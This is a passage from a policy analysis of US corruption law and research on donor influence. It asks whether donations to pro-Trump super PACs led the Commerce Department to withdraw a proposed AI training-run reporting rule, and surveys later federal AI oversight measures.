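In *McCormick*, the justices explained that legislators routinely help supporters shortly before or after taking their money. This is unavoidable as long as private donors pay for campaigns, so treating it as a crime would expose nearly every politician to prosecution. Timing alone therefore can't prove a crime.

An agreement may be "explicit" even if no one says it aloud. In *Evans v. United States* (1992), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote separately that requiring express words would let officials evade the law through "knowing winks and nods". Lower courts have disagreed about how far this reasoning applies to campaign contributions.

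*McDonnell v. United States* (2016) concerned what an official does in return for money or gifts. Virginia's governor, Bob McDonnell, and his wife accepted about $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement. The governor arranged meetings for him and hosted an event at the governor's mansion. The Court unanimously threw out McDonnell's conviction because an "official act" must be a formal use of government power on a specific matter. Setting up a meeting does not qualify by itself, but pressing another official to make a particular decision does. An official who sells only access may therefore be outside the bribery statute.

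The Court has used a similarly narrow idea of corruption to decide which limits on political money Congress may impose. In *Citizens United* (2010), it held that independent spending does not corrupt officials, and Kennedy wrote for the majority that "ingratiation and access" are not corruption. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Court struck down a cap on the total a person could give to all federal candidates and parties in an election cycle. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may act only against quid pro quo corruption or its appearance, and may not try to reduce the gratitude politicians feel toward donors or the access donors get.

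Prosecutors would face another difficulty in a case against a president. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity for official acts. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in a footnote that prosecutors in a bribery case could use public records of the act and evidence of what the president took for it. They could not use testimony or private records from the president or his advisers to probe the act itself. The barred testimony and records would often be the best evidence of whether the gift changed the decision.

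### Is the line too narrow?

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Citizens United*, wrote that the difference between selling a vote and selling access is a matter of degree. If officials routinely listen to donors and not to other people, policy will drift toward what donors want even if nobody makes a deal. The law professor Lawrence Lessig calls this "dependence corruption" in *Republic, Lost* (2011), because members of Congress come to depend on their funders as well as their voters.

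Campaign Legal Center applies this argument to AI, arguing that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for" when they dominate debate about their own regulation. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, and argues that the industry's spending drowns out such concerns. It wants stronger disclosure rules and a real separation between super PACs and candidates, but thinks only overturning the framework of *Citizens United* would solve the problem.

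Defenders of the Court's approach reply that gratitude is a normal part of democracy. A union that knocks on doors or a newspaper that endorses a candidate also hopes the candidate will listen to it afterward, and voters expect politicians to keep promises to the people who supported them. The defenders also argue that a vague definition of corruption would let prosecutors choose which politicians to charge, and federal prosecutors work for the president. They add that critics often mistake agreement for influence, because donors give to candidates who already agree with them.

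The worry about prosecutors is a good reason to keep the criminal law narrow, and the unanimous ruling in *McDonnell* shows that liberal justices shared it. It is a weaker reason to let one person give $25 million to a president's super PAC, since a cap on gifts leaves prosecutors little to interpret. Neither side's argument settles whether a particular gift changed a particular decision, which even a legal gift can do.

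### What researchers have found

The clearest evidence on access comes from an experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members who lived in the district, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group told randomly chosen offices that these people were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents.

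Congressional offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 2.4% of the time when they thought they were dealing with ordinary constituents, and 12.5% of the time when they knew the constituents were donors. Because the group assigned the descriptions at random, the difference can't be due to donors being better connected or having more in common with the member. But there were only about a dozen such meetings in all, and the experiment did not test whether they changed anyone's vote.

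Studies of votes have found much less. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make legislators less favorable to donors. In the paper's own analysis, legislators' party, beliefs and voters explained nearly all of their voting on business issues.

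The three also asked why companies spend so little if policy is for sale. Campaigns cost about $3 billion in the 2000 election cycle, while the federal government spent about $1.8 trillion a year. If a few thousand dollars could reliably buy a share of that, companies would give far more. They concluded that most donors, like people who give to charities, give because they care about the cause or enjoy taking part.

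Other researchers have found somewhat larger effects. Roscoe and Jenkins (2005) combined the results of earlier studies and concluded that contributions affected about a third of the votes examined. Thomas Stratmann (2002) compared the votes of the same House members in 1991 and 1998 on repealing limits on what banks could do, and estimated that an extra $10,000 from banks raised the chance of a vote for repeal by about 8 percentage points. His comparison is stronger than most because a member's sympathy for banks probably changed less between the two votes than the banks' contributions did.

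Votes may also be the wrong place to look for the influence of donations, because they are public and party leaders watch them closely. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman (1990) studied three House committees and found that donations were correlated with how hard sympathetic members worked on a bill, which is less visible than how they voted.

There is less research on federal agencies, but it is more relevant to a Commerce Department rule. Maria Correia (2014) found that companies with political ties, measured by contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and paid smaller penalties when they did. Those companies might have differed from others in many ways. Heitz, Wang and Wang (2023) reduced that problem by studying very close congressional elections, where luck largely determines which companies end up with an ally in office.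 Companies that had backed narrow winners later faced less enforcement from environmental regulators, with no sign that they polluted less.

*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2025), by Veljko Fotak and colleagues, is closer still, because it covers Trump's first administration. It examines about 7,000 applications by companies for exemptions from the tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials approved about one in seven. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ) in giving to Republicans went with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of approval. Giving more to Democrats went with a fall of about 3 points. If big donors had done better only because they were big companies with good lawyers, giving to either party should have gone with more approvals.

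### From Congress to a president's super PAC

The experiment on access applies best here. If a junior congressman's staff give priority to people described only as "donors", a president is likely to do the same for people who give millions or tens of millions of dollars. The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) reports that almost all the money MAGA Inc. raised after the 2024 election came in donations of $1 million or more, and Trump reportedly knows who has given.

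The weak results on votes apply much less well to agency decisions. Most of the studies measured legally capped contributions of a few thousand dollars from companies trying to influence one vote out of 435 in the House. A $5 million gift to MAGA Inc. is a thousand times the $5,000 that a corporation's political action committee may give a candidate per election. The president can also often get an agency to act without persuading anyone else. Agencies can drop a case or a proposal quietly, while members of Congress have to cast most important votes in public.

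Trump, however, can't run again, so he needs campaign money less than a congressman who is up for election every two years, though it is unclear how much this matters. The Brennan Center found that MAGA Inc.'s total was five times the previous record for a super PAC supporting a president in the year after his election, so donors evidently thought he still cared about the money.

None of these studies gives a probability that a particular multimillion-dollar gift changed a president's decision, because such gifts are too recent and too few. But the research on agencies makes it reasonable to suspect influence, although the research on Congress suggests that simple comparisons between donors' wishes and officials' actions usually exaggerate it.

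### The Winklevoss twins

Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss founded the crypto exchange Gemini. In June 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, sued the company for allegedly making false or misleading statements while the agency reviewed a proposed bitcoin futures contract in 2017. Gemini settled on January 6, 2025, two weeks before Trump took office. It paid $5 million and accepted a permanent injunction.

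In spring 2026 the CFTC and Gemini jointly asked the court to cancel the settlement. Less than a month later, on June 19, each twin gave MAGA Inc. $5 million, Brewster (2026) and his colleague Katya Schwenk reported in *Crypto Investor Twins Gave MAGA Inc. PAC $10 Million After Regulatory Win*. Michael Beckel of the watchdog group Issue One described the money as a thank-you.

These gifts came after the administration's decision, so they fail the weakest test on the list. But the twins had also given earlier. They each sent Trump's 2024 campaign $1 million in bitcoin and got back the amount over the legal limit, according to The Block's *Gemini’s Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss donate 188 bitcoins to pro-Trump PAC*. The Revolving Door Project found that they gave MAGA Inc. about $1 million between them in January 2025. In August they gave another pro-Trump committee 188 bitcoins, then worth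 about $21 million.

There is plenty of evidence that the twins agreed with Trump. When Tyler announced the bitcoin gift, he praised the "unparalleled speed" with which Trump could carry out his agenda and wrote that they wanted "three more years of it". Trump had also promised to help the whole crypto industry. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *US federal court rejects CFTC, Gemini bid to undo $5 million settlement* that the CFTC had concluded it would not have brought the case under its current standards.

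The twins clearly had access too. In July 2025 they attended the White House ceremony where Trump signed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. More importantly, they reportedly turned against Brian Quintenz, Trump's nominee to run the CFTC, and a Senate committee removed a vote on him from its schedule at the White House's request. That September Quintenz published private messages in which Tyler complained about the agency's treatment of Gemini. Quintenz wrote that the messages showed what the twins wanted from him and what he had refused to promise. Trump withdrew the nomination soon afterward.

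The messages are better evidence of influence than the $10 million, because they show that the twins wanted help with this case from the person who was about to run the agency. They don't show that donations, rather than friendship or shared politics, gave the twins their influence. A general change of policy could explain why the CFTC dropped pending crypto cases, but it explains less well why the agency tried to undo a settlement that had already been paid. A good test would be whether the CFTC offered the same to companies that had settled similar cases under Biden and given Trump nothing.

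No public evidence shows that the twins gave the money in exchange for the CFTC's action. The gifts came after the CFTC acted, which would not rule out an exchange if the twins had promised the money beforehand, but nobody has produced evidence of such a promise. The size of the gifts doesn't settle the question either. Spending $10 million just to recover $5 million makes no financial sense, but the twins might also have valued an end to the injunction or a cleaner reputation.

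In October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused the joint request from Gemini and the CFTC, and both the penalty and the injunction remain in effect, according to *Federal Judge Rejects Gemini And CFTC Joint Bid To Vacate $5 Million* (Faridi, 2026). The CFTC needed a judge's permission, unlike an agency dropping a proposed rule.

### Public Citizen's count of dropped cases

On October 8, 2026, Public Citizen published a much broader study. Corporations that benefited when the administration canceled enforcement cases had given or pledged $210.5 million to MAGA Inc. and other pro-Trump super PACs, according to the press release, which Common Dreams republished as *Corporations Benefiting From Enforcement Rollback Funnelled $200M+ to Trump-Aligned SuperPAC* (2026). The report counts executives and investors among the donors, so its subtitle, *The Cost of Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, is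 more accurate than the press release's title.

Counting investors' donations makes the total much larger but weakens the link between the donations and a decision. Public Citizen's *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, a study of Trump's first year, listed the pay-advance app EarnIn as having ties to the administration because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in it. Marc Andreessen may have given money to Trump without thinking about EarnIn.

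The total also can't show whether donors did better than other companies. The first-year study is more useful for that comparison. It found that agencies had canceled or frozen cases against 166 corporations, 55 of which had known ties to the administration, including 31 that had given to the inauguration or the White House ballroom. The other 111 had no known ties, so most of the companies that benefited apparently didn't need ties to do so. Similarly, an earlier report by the Office of Senator Chris Murphy found that one-fifth of 122 corporations with canceled or frozen cases had given to the inauguration.

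About 19% of the 166 corporations gave to the inauguration or the ballroom, but the same figure is missing for companies whose cases continued. If 19% of those companies also gave, donating made no visible difference. If only 5% did, donors were far more likely to see their cases dropped, and influence would be a serious possibility. Public Citizen could make this comparison because its tracker includes more than 500 cases that Trump inherited, not just the canceled ones.

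Some of the dropped cases have explanations that apply to donors and non-donors alike. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission dismissed a case against Amazon, which gave $1 million to the inauguration, after Trump told all agencies to stop relying on the legal theory behind the case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which accounted for 45 of the 159 canceled or frozen cases, had frozen all its investigations at once.

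In its study, Public Citizen also blames the administration for a large penalty reduction that a federal judge made in August 2024, while Biden was still president. It calculated that companies had avoided $3.1 billion in penalties, and attributed 58% of this to the crypto company Ripple, which gave $4.9 million to the inauguration. Biden's SEC had sought $1.95 billion from Ripple, but the judge set the penalty at $125 million, and the case ended at that figure.

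Public Citizen acknowledges some of the limits. In its first-year study, it warns that an investigation does not prove that a company broke the law, and that another administration might not have pursued every case. Its research director, Rick Claypool, conceded in OtherWords that "we may not know exactly what favors corporations might seek", but thought it reasonable to assume that ending investigations was high on the list. That is a sensible guess about what donors want. The October total shows that people with a stake in dropped cases gave a great deal of money, but not how many of those cases the administration would have dropped anyway.

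## Whether the donations led to the withdrawal

The gifts on Brewster's list probably did not decide what happened to the reporting rule. In December 2023, before any of the gifts and nine months before BIS proposed the rule, Trump promised to cancel the order behind it. He canceled it on his first day in office, when MAGA Inc. had received only $5 million of the $41 million. A later gift could still have hastened the formal withdrawal, and Musk's much larger spending on the 2024 election may have mattered more than anything on the list.

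### Gifts and decisions in order

The last column of this table separates gifts made before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 from gifts made after that but before BIS withdrew the rule.

| Date | Event | If a gift, which decisions did it precede? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel Biden's AI order | |
| July 8, 2024 | The Republican platform repeats the promise | |
| 2024 | Musk spends about $290 million on the elections; Andreessen and Horowitz give $7 million to a pro-Trump group | Both |
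| September 11, 2024 | BIS proposes the reporting rule | |
| Around January 2025 | Altman, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia give about $1 million each to the inaugural fund | Both |
| January 14, 2025 | Tools for Humanity gives MAGA Inc. $5 million, and AMD gives $1 million | Both |
| **January 20, 2025** | **Trump revokes Biden's order** | |
| February and March 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz give MAGA Inc. $6 million | Only the December withdrawal |
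| June 27, 2025 | Musk gives MAGA Inc. $5 million | Only the December withdrawal |
| September 4, 2025 | BIS still lists the rule on its agenda | |
| September 2025 | The Brockmans give MAGA Inc. $25 million | Only the December withdrawal |
| Second half of 2025 | Asha Jadeja gives MAGA Inc. $5 million | At most the December withdrawal |
| **December 2025** | **BIS withdraws the rule** | |

Of the $41 million on Brewster's list, $36 million (88%) arrived after the revocation. That money could have influenced the withdrawal only if officials were still undecided about the rule, and there is little sign that they were.

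Adding the 2024 election and the inauguration reverses the proportions. More than $300 million came before the revocation, nearly all of it from Musk.

### Trump's promises

Trump made the first promise at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, about five weeks after Biden signed the order. "When I'm reelected, I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, and claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had used it that way. His complaint was about free speech, and he does not seem to have mentioned reports, computing thresholds or the cost to developers.

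The Republican Party (2024) included the promise in its platform seven months later. The party called the order "dangerous" and said it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The industry's complaint about innovation now came before the complaint about ideology.

Andreessen and Horowitz may have influenced this change. Fortune (2024) reported that on the podcast where they endorsed Trump that July, Horowitz read the platform's promise aloud and said it "sounds like a good plan to me". He added that he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. They could have suggested the language about innovation, or Trump could have told them what he planned. Either way, Trump had promised to cancel the order before the platform did.

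Republicans had their own reasons to dislike the order. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the free-market think tank, called the Republican platform's promise an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone.

Both promises concerned Biden's order. The reporting rule did not exist yet, and a president could have canceled the order while keeping the reports. But someone who had read the platform in July 2024 would have expected a Trump administration to drop the rule.

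### The case for influence

The best evidence that a donor wanted this policy gone is Andreessen's public criticism of it. In July 2024, Fortune reported that he had criticized the part of Biden's order that subjected the most powerful AI systems, those above a computing threshold, to government scrutiny. BIS wrote the reporting rule to carry out that part of the order. Andreessen made the criticism before he gave MAGA Inc. $3 million.

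The donors also had access to Trump. Andreessen and Horowitz had dinner with him, and Musk worked in the White House for the first months of the administration. In early September 2025, Trump hosted tech leaders at the White House, with Altman and Brockman on the guest list. Brockman and his wife gave their $25 million that same month.

Musk was in the Oval Office in December 2025, the month BIS withdrew the rule. Trump reportedly "spent hours" there talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, and asked it how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) described the meeting in a letter to Trump, citing an article in TIME. The letter doesn't connect the meeting with the reporting rule, but it does show that a donor whose company would have had to file reports could get hours of the president's time that month.

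The size of the Brockmans' gift also deserves attention. They had never given on this scale, Brockman's company was likely to train models above the threshold, and BIS withdrew the rule less than three months after the gift. The Decoder suggested that large donors like Brockman might hope for access or influence over policy, which is a reasonable guess about anyone who gives $25 million to a president's super PAC.

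Trump's officials also had a choice, since revoking Biden's order did not force BIS to drop the rule. In January 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) directed agencies to revise or rescind actions under Biden's order that were "inconsistent with enhancing America's leadership in AI". BIS had argued that the reports would help the defense industry keep up with other countries. An official could have used that argument to save a version of the rule, and a donor could have given officials a reason not to try.

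Together, this evidence is enough to justify an investigation. Trump has called MAGA Inc.'s money his own, the decision was made quietly, and research on federal agencies suggests that donors get the best results from quiet decisions.

### The case against

Trump's position did not change after any of the gifts. He opposed Biden's order in 2023, revoked it in January 2025, and was still dismissing calls for AI regulation in September 2026. If a gift had bought the withdrawal, one would expect some sign that officials had meant to keep the rule until the money arrived. The only such sign is the September 2025 agenda entry, which may have been an oversight.

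The administration was also cutting regulation generally. The 2024 platform listed cutting "costly and burdensome regulations" among its twenty main promises. On September 26, 2025, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI. That request could explain why someone at BIS revisited an old AI proposal that fall, but it asked about existing rules, and the reporting rule had never taken effect.

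The request also let AI companies ask for what they wanted without donating. If a company named the reporting rule in its response, BIS could have withdrawn the rule for that reason, without considering donations to MAGA Inc.

It is also not very suspicious that BIS gave no reason. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the government's website gave no reason either when Commerce withdrew its draft rule on AI chip exports in March 2026.

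The donors don't fit neatly with the theory that donations led to the withdrawal. Andreessen had the clearest objection to the policy, but he made his last known gift of that year more than eight months before the withdrawal. The Brockmans gave at the most suspicious time, but in 2024 OpenAI had told BIS how to improve the rule rather than urging it to abandon the rule. Tools for Humanity had almost no reason to care about the rule.

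Musk had been more worried about AI than most of the officials writing the rule. He called for a moratorium on advanced AI development in 2023 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, 2025), and he publicly supported California's SB 1047 in August 2024. He may have changed his mind as xAI grew, but he is unlikely to have donated money to end a requirement to send a quarterly email.

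Other tech leaders who welcomed Trump had no clear demand. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, was in Washington for the inauguration. In an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he called Biden's order too long but wouldn't name anything harmful in it, and he strongly agreed with parts of it.

### What would have happened without the gifts

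Suppose the Trump administration would have had a 5% chance of adopting some version of the rule without any gifts to MAGA Inc. The gifts could then have raised the chance of its failure from 95% to at most 100%. The 5% is a guess, but a much higher figure is hard to defend, because Trump had campaigned against the order, he told agencies to undo actions taken under it, and no official is known to have argued for keeping the rule.

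The proposal might have had a slightly better chance of adoption if BIS had left it on its agenda until spring 2026. By then Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House, and officials wanted to know more about what AI companies were building. BIS could have amended and adopted the pending proposal without starting again. But the White House chose a voluntary system, and its draft order ruled out mandatory licensing. The administration was nervous about even a voluntary program, so it probably wouldn't have finished Biden's mandatory reporting rule.

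A gift could more plausibly have affected the timing of the withdrawal. Perhaps BIS would have left the proposal on the agenda for another year if nobody had complained. The extra year would have made almost no practical difference, because companies had no duty to report under a proposed rule.

The 2024 election money is harder to dismiss as a cause. Had Kamala Harris won, BIS would probably have finished the rule. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by about 230,000 votes combined, and winning those three states would have made Harris president. Musk's $290 million may have moved that many votes, though nobody can say whether it did. If so, his money ended the rule as a side effect of electing a candidate who had already promised to cancel Biden's order. That influence would have come through voters and would not require Trump to have done Musk a favor.

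### Did the policy attract the money?

There is good evidence that Trump's AI policy prompted Andreessen's and Horowitz's donations. Trump made his promise, the party put it in the platform, and Horowitz read it aloud as a reason for supporting him. The two men gave to MAGA Inc. after Trump had kept it. The Brockmans gave after eight months in which the administration had attacked AI regulation and backed OpenAI's data centers. Donors often reward a politician for doing what they like, and may hope for more of it.

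Trump called bitcoin a scam in 2021. In 2024, while crypto companies and investors were spending heavily on politics, he ran on a platform that promised to end the Democrats' "crypto crackdown". A reversal that coincides with such spending is what one would expect if money were changing policy, though it isn't proof, since crypto owners are also voters. By contrast, Trump had no earlier position to reverse on Biden's AI order.

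The two explanations can both be true. If Trump noticed that opposing AI rules brought in money, he had a further reason to keep opposing them, even if he didn't start because of the money. The donations could have made him less willing to reconsider without changing any single decision. This kind of influence is realistic, but it can't be detected from election filings.

In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Mike Masnick (2026), the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, offers another explanation for Andreessen and Horowitz's support. He argues that they mainly wanted access and power. On the 2024 podcast, they complained at length that they had tried and failed to meet Biden. They had met his chief of staff, his national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Raimondo's department proposed the reporting rule two months after the podcast, so meeting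 her had evidently not been enough to stop it.

### The order Trump postponed in May 2026

A later episode shows influence over Trump's AI policy much more clearly. On May 20, 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. Officials called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

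The order was mild and mostly told the government to improve its own cybersecurity. AI companies could also have chosen to give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the leaked draft expressly denied creating any "mandatory governmental licensing" requirement.

David Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI and crypto adviser in March, but he attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. He then called Trump on Thursday morning. One official told reporters that Sacks did this "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Kahn, citing Politico, writes that Sacks told Trump voluntary testing could become licensing in practice and slow releases. Sacks also warned that a future administration could make the testing compulsory.

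Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation".

Trump signed an order on June 2, twelve days later. It asked companies to submit models for review 30 days before release, down from as many as 90 in the draft. The calls may have led to the shorter review, but other people were also arguing over the text, including officials who disagreed about which agency should be in charge. The reporting rule can't be compared with an earlier version in the same way, because no draft of a final version has become public.

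Reporters learned who called Trump, when they called, and what at least one of them said. An official also said that one call changed the outcome. The public has no such information about the withdrawal of the reporting rule, perhaps partly because nobody was watching. Journalists notice when the White House cancels a ceremony with five companies' leaders on the guest list, but the agenda edition showing that BIS had withdrawn the rule came out seven months late.

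The May episode is also evidence that access can matter more than donations. Sacks had given $400,000 to pro-Trump super PACs and raised more from others, which is modest for this group. OpenAI and Anthropic had both favored the order, and people close to OpenAI had given MAGA Inc. $30 million in 2025, six times what Musk gave it that year, but the signing was still postponed. The episode doesn't prove that money was irrelevant, though, because Musk had spent far more than $30 million in 2024.

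If Trump "just hates regulation", the callers only had to remind him that the order was regulation. The same would have been true of the reporting rule, which was compulsory and came from Biden, so probably nobody needed to pay him to oppose it.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Donations did not protect AI companies the following month, when the administration used export controls against two of Anthropic's models and pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, Sol, to about 20 approved partners. Companies feared that pushing too hard for clarity would bring retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which relayed Politico's reporting. One policy adviser who works with the leading developers described them as "walking on eggshells". The companies' fear suggests they did not think they had bought the government's cooperation.

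The administration treated Anthropic, which had given Trump's projects only $50,000, more harshly than OpenAI. That difference could be a reward for OpenAI's donors, but it could also reflect Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon and officials' specific security concerns about its models. Two companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The June restrictions are only weak evidence about the reporting rule. A president may disappoint his donors in a national security scare and still do them a small favor that nobody notices. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a shift from a hands-off approach to interventions in particular companies, with few published standards. This shift could make a company's relationship with the White House more valuable, so donors may have more reason to give in 2026 than in 2025.

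### How strong a link the evidence shows

The public record clearly supports a link in the two weakest senses of the word. All four gifts came before the formal withdrawal, and Andreessen and Horowitz already agreed with Trump about Biden's order.

The donors had plenty of access to Trump, but nobody has shown that their gifts bought it. Andreessen and Horowitz had their dinner with Trump months before their 2025 gifts to MAGA Inc., although Trump surely knew that they were rich and might donate. Musk was a close adviser for reasons that went well beyond his $5 million gift in June 2025. The dinner is also the only time any of these donors is known to have discussed anything close to the subject of the rule with Trump, and it took place before BIS proposed the rule.

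No public evidence shows that a donation changed the decision to withdraw the rule, and Trump's earlier promises make it unlikely that one did. There is also no evidence of an exchange, so the petition's accusation of a "quid pro quo" is unsupported.

### Records that could change the picture

Some of the missing evidence probably exists. The most useful records would be:

- **BIS's emails and drafts from 2025.** An instruction from February to abandon the rule would mean that the Brockmans' gift came too late to matter. A draft final rule from August would make their gift look much more important.
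- **The paperwork for the agenda entry.** Someone at Commerce marked the rule as withdrawn, and someone probably approved the change. Their messages might give a reason.
- **Calendars and call logs** of Sacks, the commerce secretary and the head of BIS, which would show whether they met donors in the fall of 2025.
- **MAGA Inc.'s correspondence with donors**, which might show what they asked for or what fundraisers offered them.
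- **Responses to the September 2025 request for rules that hinder AI**, which might show whether a donor's company had asked the government to drop this one.

Calendars showing that AI executives met with officials would be weak evidence on their own, since the executives had many reasons to meet with them. Investigators would need a message or testimony that mentioned the rule.

Anyone can request Commerce's records under the Freedom of Information Act, although agencies may withhold internal advice and often take months or years to answer. The public cannot request the president's own records until five years after he leaves office, which for Trump would be January 2034. Congress can demand both kinds of records sooner, and it can question officials under oath.

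No congressional committee, inspector general or prosecutor has announced an inquiry into the withdrawal, and there is no sign of a lawsuit or public records request about it. The Resistbot petition asked Congress to investigate, but only 11 people had signed it at one count.

Senators have questioned companies about their donations in two inquiries, but neither was about the reporting rule. On January 17, 2025, three days before Trump revoked Biden's order, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet asked seven tech companies to explain their gifts to the inaugural fund, according to *Warren, Bennet Question Big Tech CEOs on Million-Dollar Gifts* (Warren's office, 2025). They told Altman he had "a clear and direct interest in obtaining favors" from Trump. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Altman believed Trump would lead the country at a pivotal moment for AI, according to *OpenAI's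 Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* (Axios, 2025). In December 2025, the month of the withdrawal, Warren and other senators questioned companies about their donations to the White House ballroom.

House Judiciary Committee Democrats wrote to Trump in October 2026 that anything he or his White House staff had typed into a chatbot for official business, along with the answers, belonged to the government and that the law required him to preserve it. Earlier investigators never had this kind of record. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, called the demand a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if Democrats won the House. Democrats won the midterms the following week, so their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027. The letter covers the White House but not the Commerce Department,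 where an investigation of the rule would have to start.

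## What AI companies must report today

No federal rule requires AI companies to report large training runs or computing clusters. The US government relies instead on pressure and on voluntary arrangements, some of them secret. California and the European Union require companies to disclose much of what BIS wanted to know, but the information goes to the public or to state and EU officials.

### The voluntary review before release

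On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told several agencies to design a way for developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. The agencies had until August 1, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity abilities, including hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

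Some summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, describe this as 30 days before public release. The order's wording suggests an earlier date, because developers sometimes give a new model to selected partners well before releasing it to the public.

The order does not call for information from developers about planned training runs, computing clusters, the security of model weights or the results of their own tests. Only dangerous cyber abilities bring a model under the order, so a model that was very helpful to someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The proposed rule would have had developers report on both abilities.

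The new system only loosely resembles a mandatory Biden-era requirement, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says it mirrors that requirement closely. Biden wanted developers to report the results of their own tests, and he never required them to hand over a model for review. A closer precedent is the voluntary agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic made with the government's AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The institute tested models before release and later published results for one of Anthropic's, as Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) points out, whereas the NSA's tests are classified.

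The order also rules out using this system to create mandatory licensing. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying that such oversight "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### Export controls against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. About six months earlier, BIS had withdrawn a rule that would have let it ask questions about such models but not take them off the market.

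In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the free-market analyst Adam Thierer objected to "politically unfavored actors" having to pull models off the global market late on a Friday afternoon. He concluded that the government's review was "not voluntary at all".

He has a point about the largest companies. A developer that has watched Commerce shut down a competitor's best product will find it hard to refuse a request for early access. But the pressure works only on companies that officials are already watching, and those companies still have no list of what to report or when. A less prominent developer could train a dangerous model without Commerce contacting it.

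### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among the six.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to computer systems. Some of the companies had already taken some of these steps.

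The auditors' reports go to the company's board. The published commitments don't require the company to make them public or send them to the government, so the accord might make companies safer while officials learn little from it.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published some after meeting with the companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is supposed to have an internal team monitoring safety, an external auditor, and a public timeline for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The audits have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and wait years for the first report.

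The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Administration officials also circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that polices its own members, but the draft stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### Reporting accidents to the White House

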